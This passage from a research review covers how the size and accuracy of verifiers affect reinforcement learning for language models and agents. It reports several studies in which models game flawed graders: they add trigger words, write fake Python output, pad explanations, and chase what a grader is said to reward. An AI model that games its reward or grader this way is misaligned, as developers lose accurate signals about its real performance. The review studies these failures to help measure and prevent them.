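Hou argues that dividing rewards by their standard deviation exactly compensates for the weaker signal. That seems too strong, because flipped verdicts also add to the standard deviation. If half the answers are right, the standard deviation stays at 0.5 while the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The optimiser's rescaling may compensate for the smaller gap. Hou also trained with the exact checker only once, so the percentages in the last column are rough.

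The format-only checker shows the limit of averaging. After training against it, the model used the required format 97% of the time, earning nearly the maximum reward, but achieved less than a third of the possible gain in accuracy.

### Errors an agent can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separated random from systematic verifier errors more fully, by training models with 1.7B and 7B parameters on sums with decimals. Random errors only slowed training. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved.

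Verifiers that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage to the models' accuracy. When the verifier passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word, kept doing the arithmetic, and levelled off below their normal accuracy. When the trigger was "python", they wrote imitation Python code with a made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

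Checking with an exact verifier at one step in ten largely fixed the runs that had levelled off, but the collapsing runs needed it at every second step. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) adds that models exploited an error more when more prompts shared it, perhaps because the same trick then earned rewards on all of them.

### Measuring a verifier before and after training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task closer to agents' work, in which a program can compute the true score exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an agent's tool call based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. A 4B model has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can find every minimal set of features that forces the decision. The true score rewards citing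 the features that matter and leaving out the rest.

They then made faulty versions of this scorer. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. They trained the same model against each version for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where two numbers appear, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Its own score at the end | True score on new cases |
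|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Merges some similar features | 0.03 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Asks only whether the cited features suffice | 0.21 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.714 |

The model learned to cite irrelevant features when trained against either of the two verifiers that didn't penalise them. In one case it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. On new cases, the verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave the trained model 0.940, while the model's true score had fallen to 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision gave almost every attempt full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal.

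Random misreading did about as much harm as padding. This seems to contradict Hou's result, but this verifier was much noisier than one that flips a tenth of its verdicts, because with ten features to misread, a 15% error rate affects about 80% of explanations. The score it gave was also low, so a developer could at least have seen that something was wrong, whereas the padded explanations received a nearly perfect score.

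In the original set of runs, Arunkumar and colleagues could summarise the harm as

loss of true score ≈ b × selection error × share of steps with a training signal,

with b = 1.81 for verifiers that score too generously and 0.77 for those that score too harshly. They rebuilt the experiment with different software and hardware, and added a second model. Generous verifiers again did more damage for the same selection error, but b dropped to 0.57 and 0.18. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the change. Selection error therefore looks useful for deciding which verifiers to distrust, though it can't yet say how much accuracy they will cost. An LLM judge with a low selection error of 0.09 did no measurable harm in its one run.

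### Models that aim for the grader's approval

Gao and colleagues warned that their law might break down once models became capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found signs that models were moving towards this. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained each one on invented documents claiming that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader was said to favour.

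This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue whatever its grader rewards, as well as particular tricks. Such a model might search for a new verifier's weaknesses from the start, instead of finding them by chance over many training steps. The verifier's error rates on older agents' attempts would then be a poor predictor of its error rates on this model's attempts.

### Delayed, and rarely removed

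A larger verifier mostly delays overoptimisation and makes it milder. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, the decline disappears only if β is zero. β fell as proxies grew, but the largest had 3 billion parameters, half the size of the gold model, so the experiment can't show whether β would ever reach zero. A verifier that never accepts a wrong attempt, such as a proof checker, does prevent overoptimisation with respect to correctness, but because of how it checks rather than its size.

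*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared a weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. During training, each graded a 7B model's answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three leading models checked the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker verifier but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended.

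The stronger verifier couldn't fix flaws in the criteria, which mostly rewarded answers for including particular points. Training therefore made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Judges who saw the criteria preferred the trained model, while those who didn't preferred the original. The equivalent for an agent would be a verifier that perfectly applies an incomplete set of requirements.

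As *LongR* and *SWE-RM* showed, neither size nor success at selection reliably predicts how well a verifier will serve as a reward.

A team can't tell from the verifier's own scores when the decline has begun. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for verifiers that accept every correct answer. The prompts, answers and verdicts recorded during training would be the same whether some accepted answers were wrong or all of them were right, so no analysis of the record is guaranteed to tell the two cases apart. Checking a sample of accepted answers by other means provides the missing information. In their experiments, training with these checks reduced the accepted errors while correct answers became more common.

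Warning signs that take less compute may still work in practice, though without any guarantee. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probability the model assigned to its own criteria-guided answers with and without the criteria in its context. In all four of their main runs, the gap between the two probabilities was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three reference models rated the answers highest, whereas the weaker verifier's score kept rising almost to the end.

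## Do the trends carry over to other tasks and models?

The claim that a verifier's gains generalize can mean three things. A verifier trained on one set of tasks may still pick good attempts when the tasks or the agent change. The curve relating accuracy to the verifier's size, data or computation may keep its shape for the new tasks or agent. Or a curve fitted to small verifiers may correctly predict how much a larger one will help.

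Verifiers can help on a new kind of task without following the same scaling trend, and a trend may not continue beyond the sizes tested. Suppose verifiers with 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters add 4, 8 and 12 points to an agent's accuracy on coding tasks, and 4, 5 and 5 points on web research. All three help on both kinds of task, but increasing verifier size helps much less on web research. Extending the coding trend would predict a 16-point gain from a 64-billion-parameter verifier, which could be wrong even for coding.

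Most papers test only whether a verifier still works on other tasks or models, and the results are mixed. SWE-RM kept a 4.2-point lead over an older scorer on an agent that had supplied none of SWE-RM's training data, but Pan and colleagues' verifier did slightly worse than no verifier on newer agents. There is less evidence on whether the trends keep the same shape, and it mostly shows differences. For example, as total computation increased, the best split between attempts and checks changed at a different rate for each of the three models that Singhi and colleagues studied. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to results from up to 1,000 attempts and correctly predicted results for 60,000, but they studied chat responses and extrapolated the number of attempts, not the verifier's size. Nobody seems to have predicted how much a larger verifier would help an agent before running it.

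### Planning from a small sample

The best test of prediction so far is by Iyengar, who used stored results from seven benchmarks, 26 models and 175 agent systems. The method starts with a pilot, a small set of attempts with correct labels and the verifier's verdicts. It uses the pilot to estimate how much tasks vary in difficulty, how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake, and how strongly errors are correlated between models and between repeated checks. The success formula uses these estimates to predict accuracy for every way of spending the budget, and the planner picks the option with the highest predicted accuracy.

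In most tests, Iyengar ran the pilot on a random half of a benchmark's tasks, with 32 attempts at each, and measured the planner's choice on the other half. The table shows how many points of accuracy each choice lost compared with the best option in hindsight. The fixed rules include always using the strongest model and always using the same acceptance threshold.

| Benchmark and verifier | Planner | Best fixed rule | Worst fixed rule |
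|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.5 | 12.0 | 19.8 |
| CodeContests (competition programming), simulated verifier | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| CodeContests, real tests | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified agent, patch judge | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The smallest loss was 0.02 points, for choosing how many times to check each answer on GPQA. The planner's large advantage on MATH is partly artificial. At small budgets, a single answer from the 70B model exceeded the budget, so the rule of using the strongest model produced no answers. The planner instead generated three answers from the 8B model and solved 36% of the problems. A person applying the rule would presumably have done something similar. On CodeContests with real tests, the planner's lead over the strongest-model rule could be due to chance.

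The SWE-bench result is the only one that involves an agent and a verifier. With one attempt per issue, the planner didn't use the judge. With two it set a lenient threshold, and from four it set a stricter one. It had to account for differences in the judge's error rates between issues, since a version that used average rates lost 2.4 points. But the planner could choose only among thresholds, and submitting the highest-scoring patch had done better than any of them. Coming close to the best available option is therefore weaker evidence for the planner than it seems.

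Planning is easier than forecasting because the planner only has to rank the options. Iyengar proves that

points lost ≤ prediction error on the chosen option − prediction error on the best option,

where each error is the predicted accuracy minus the true one. If the pilot tasks happen to be unusually easy, the predictions for all the options will be too high by similar amounts, and the errors mostly cancel. On MATH, the worst prediction at each budget was off by 11 points on average, yet the planner lost only half a point.

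### Forecasting beyond the pilot

Iyengar also used the formula to forecast accuracy with many more attempts than the pilot contained, and compared these forecasts with those from a power law. The power law was a curve fitted to the pilot's accuracy and extended without any model of the verifier. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Quantity forecast | Most attempts | Formula | Power law |
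|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, real tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, real tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench agent, judge with a threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| SWE-bench agent, highest judge score | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MATH and CodeContests, coverage | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 175 SWE-bench systems, coverage | 167 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

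The formula has its largest advantage over a power law fitted to the early attempts when false accepts make accuracy level off, because the power law keeps predicting growth. It has no advantage for coverage, which doesn't depend on the verifier. It is less accurate than the power law when the system submits the highest-scoring attempt, which is how many coding-agent verifiers work. Those forecasts depend on the few attempts with the highest scores, and a small pilot contains little information about them. When Iyengar replaced the observed spread of scores with a normal distribution, the forecast for 16 attempts went from slightly too high to 7 points too low.

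One forecast came close to the measured gain from verifier scaling. On GPQA, each check went to one of eight judges at random. With 64 attempts, making nine checks per answer instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points, and Iyengar's method predicted 4.6. When it used the judges' average error rates instead of their rates on individual tasks, it predicted 10.0. However, the pilot already contained verdicts from all eight judges, and predicting the effect of a judge that nobody has run yet is much harder.

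The 175 agent systems also provide less evidence than one might expect from so many. Iyengar treated each system submitted to SWE-bench Verified as one attempt and used a pilot of 4 to 32 systems to forecast coverage for the rest. No common verifier judged these attempts, so the test addresses coverage but not verification. When a small pilot contained only the oldest systems, every method greatly underestimated coverage because later systems were much stronger.

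In all of these tests, the unseen tasks came from the same benchmark as the pilot. The method works across several kinds of task, but it needs a new pilot for each one and whenever the agent or verifier changes. A team can use it to decide how to spend its budget, but not to predict how a verifier twice the size would perform.

### Two kinds of research to check

Progress in verification also differs sharply between domains, even when the task in each is to judge research. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) studied AI-written economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Their project had generated 1,000 of these papers, far too many to check by hand. They classified the types of research errors and measured how many known errors different AI verifiers could find.

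The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% detection rate applies to papers with a single error, and verifiers found a smaller share when a paper contained several. Their confidence scores were also too poorly calibrated to show which papers a person should check. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of reported errors that are real, on an earlier model, so there is no precision figure to go with the 99%. A verifier can find nearly every error partly by reporting many that don't exist. The trend also comes from successive models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't show how much size, data or computation each contributed.

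Models have improved much more slowly at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The models agreed with it about 41% to 60% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did best. Guessing would give 50%.

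With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

### Why the results differ so much

Noisy labels are a plausible cause. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about how experiments would turn out, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

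A rough calculation suggests that noise explains only a small part of the models' low scores. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and the label and the second opinion are each right with probability g, independently of each other. They agree 77% of the time if

g² + (1 − g)² = 0.77,

which gives g ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would then match 87% of the labels, and a judge that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. Cleaner labels would raise Fable 5's score by only about 4 points. The calculation does assume that a right answer exists, which is less certain for research proposals than for a statistical error.

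The models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its motivating question, even though their instructions, which the researchers also received, said not to focus on this. Repeating a check can't fix this kind of error. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

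Fable 5 rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, but no other model improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent roughly ten minutes per proposal, and the model couldn't search the web. Both the labels and the models might improve with more effort.

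Unlike the proposals, the policy papers contained claims with answers that a verifier could look for, such as which data a paper used or what its regression found. The benchmark also sorts papers by whether they contain one error or two, so its creators probably planted the errors, and planted errors may be easier to find than an AI's own. But planted errors can still be hard to find. When Wang, He and colleagues inserted single flaws into research agents' work, the best judge scored the original above the flawed version only about half the time, with ties counting as failures.

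Research judgment seems to be harder for AI in some settings than in others. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a fixed coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less experimental computation (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Unlike the models in TASTE, it could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, and it was scored on measured outcomes instead of opinions. This suggests that feedback and objective answers matter, although designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills.

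The shape of a trend can depend heavily on the measure. In the same study, Sherburn found that frontier models' advantage, measured by computation saved, had been doubling every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The same models' final scores showed no acceleration.

### An experiment that could decide the question

To test for a general law of verifier size, researchers would have to change only the size and predict the largest verifier's results before testing it. They could train verifiers with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters from one model family, using the same data, context length and training method. Training each size at least twice would show how much results vary by chance.

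All the verifiers would then score the same stored attempts. A reasonable set would be three agent models of different strengths in four task families (software repair, command-line work, desktop computer use and web research), with 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks. One agent and one task family should supply no training data, so the experiment also tests whether the verifiers work on new agents and new kinds of task.

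This comes to 192,000 agent runs, which is a lot but less than half of the more than 400,000 trajectories that Shum and colleagues produced while building one verifier. Iyengar has written software for a smaller version, in which one agent makes 64 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue. That version would take 32,000 runs, and nobody has reported running it.

Even if a scaling law held for every task and model, the gains in accuracy could differ widely, because the verifier multiplies the odds that a submission is correct by the ratio of its true-accept rate to its false-accept rate. Suppose this ratio is 3 for the 1B verifier and grows by a quarter with every doubling in size, reaching about 9.2 at 32B. The precision ceiling then rises from 56% to 80% if 30% of attempts are correct, but only from 92% to 97% if 80% are correct. The researchers should therefore fit the growth of the ratio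 within each task and use it to calculate accuracy for each agent. For systems that submit the highest-scoring attempt, they would need the ratio among the top-scoring attempts, where Iyengar's forecasts were weakest. They should also compare their predictions with those from a simple curve fitted directly to accuracy.

They would fit both on the four smaller verifiers and publish predictions for the 32B verifier, with 95% intervals, before running it. Three agents and four task families give 12 predictions. If the intervals are accurate and the misses are independent, three or more of the results would fall outside their intervals only about 2% of the time.

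The comparison also needs baselines that use the same amount of computation. One reading by the 32B verifier takes about as much computation as 32 readings by the 1B verifier, so one baseline should give the 1B verifier 32 readings. A second would use the same computation for more attempts, and a third would use it for a small verifier that can run its own checks.

The labels also need an audit, because a larger verifier may correctly reject patches that weak tests accept, and so appear less accurate. Checking a random sample of attempts, plus those on which the small and large verifiers disagree, would catch many of these labelling errors. Neither the audit nor the final labels should rely on the tests used to label the training data. In at least one task family, the researchers should also compare how verifiers do on planted errors and on the agent's own errors, to see whether verifier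 size helps equally with both.

The most direct evidence against a general law would be three or more misses among the 12 predictions, or predictions no more accurate than assuming that the 32B verifier performs like the 8B one. If the ratio grew at clearly different rates in different task families, each family might have its own law, but a curve from coding would be little help in predicting results for web research. If the 1B verifier matched larger ones when given equal computation, the useful law would be about computation rather than size. If larger verifiers clearly failed to help in even one family, no law could cover all agent tasks, regardless of the average result.
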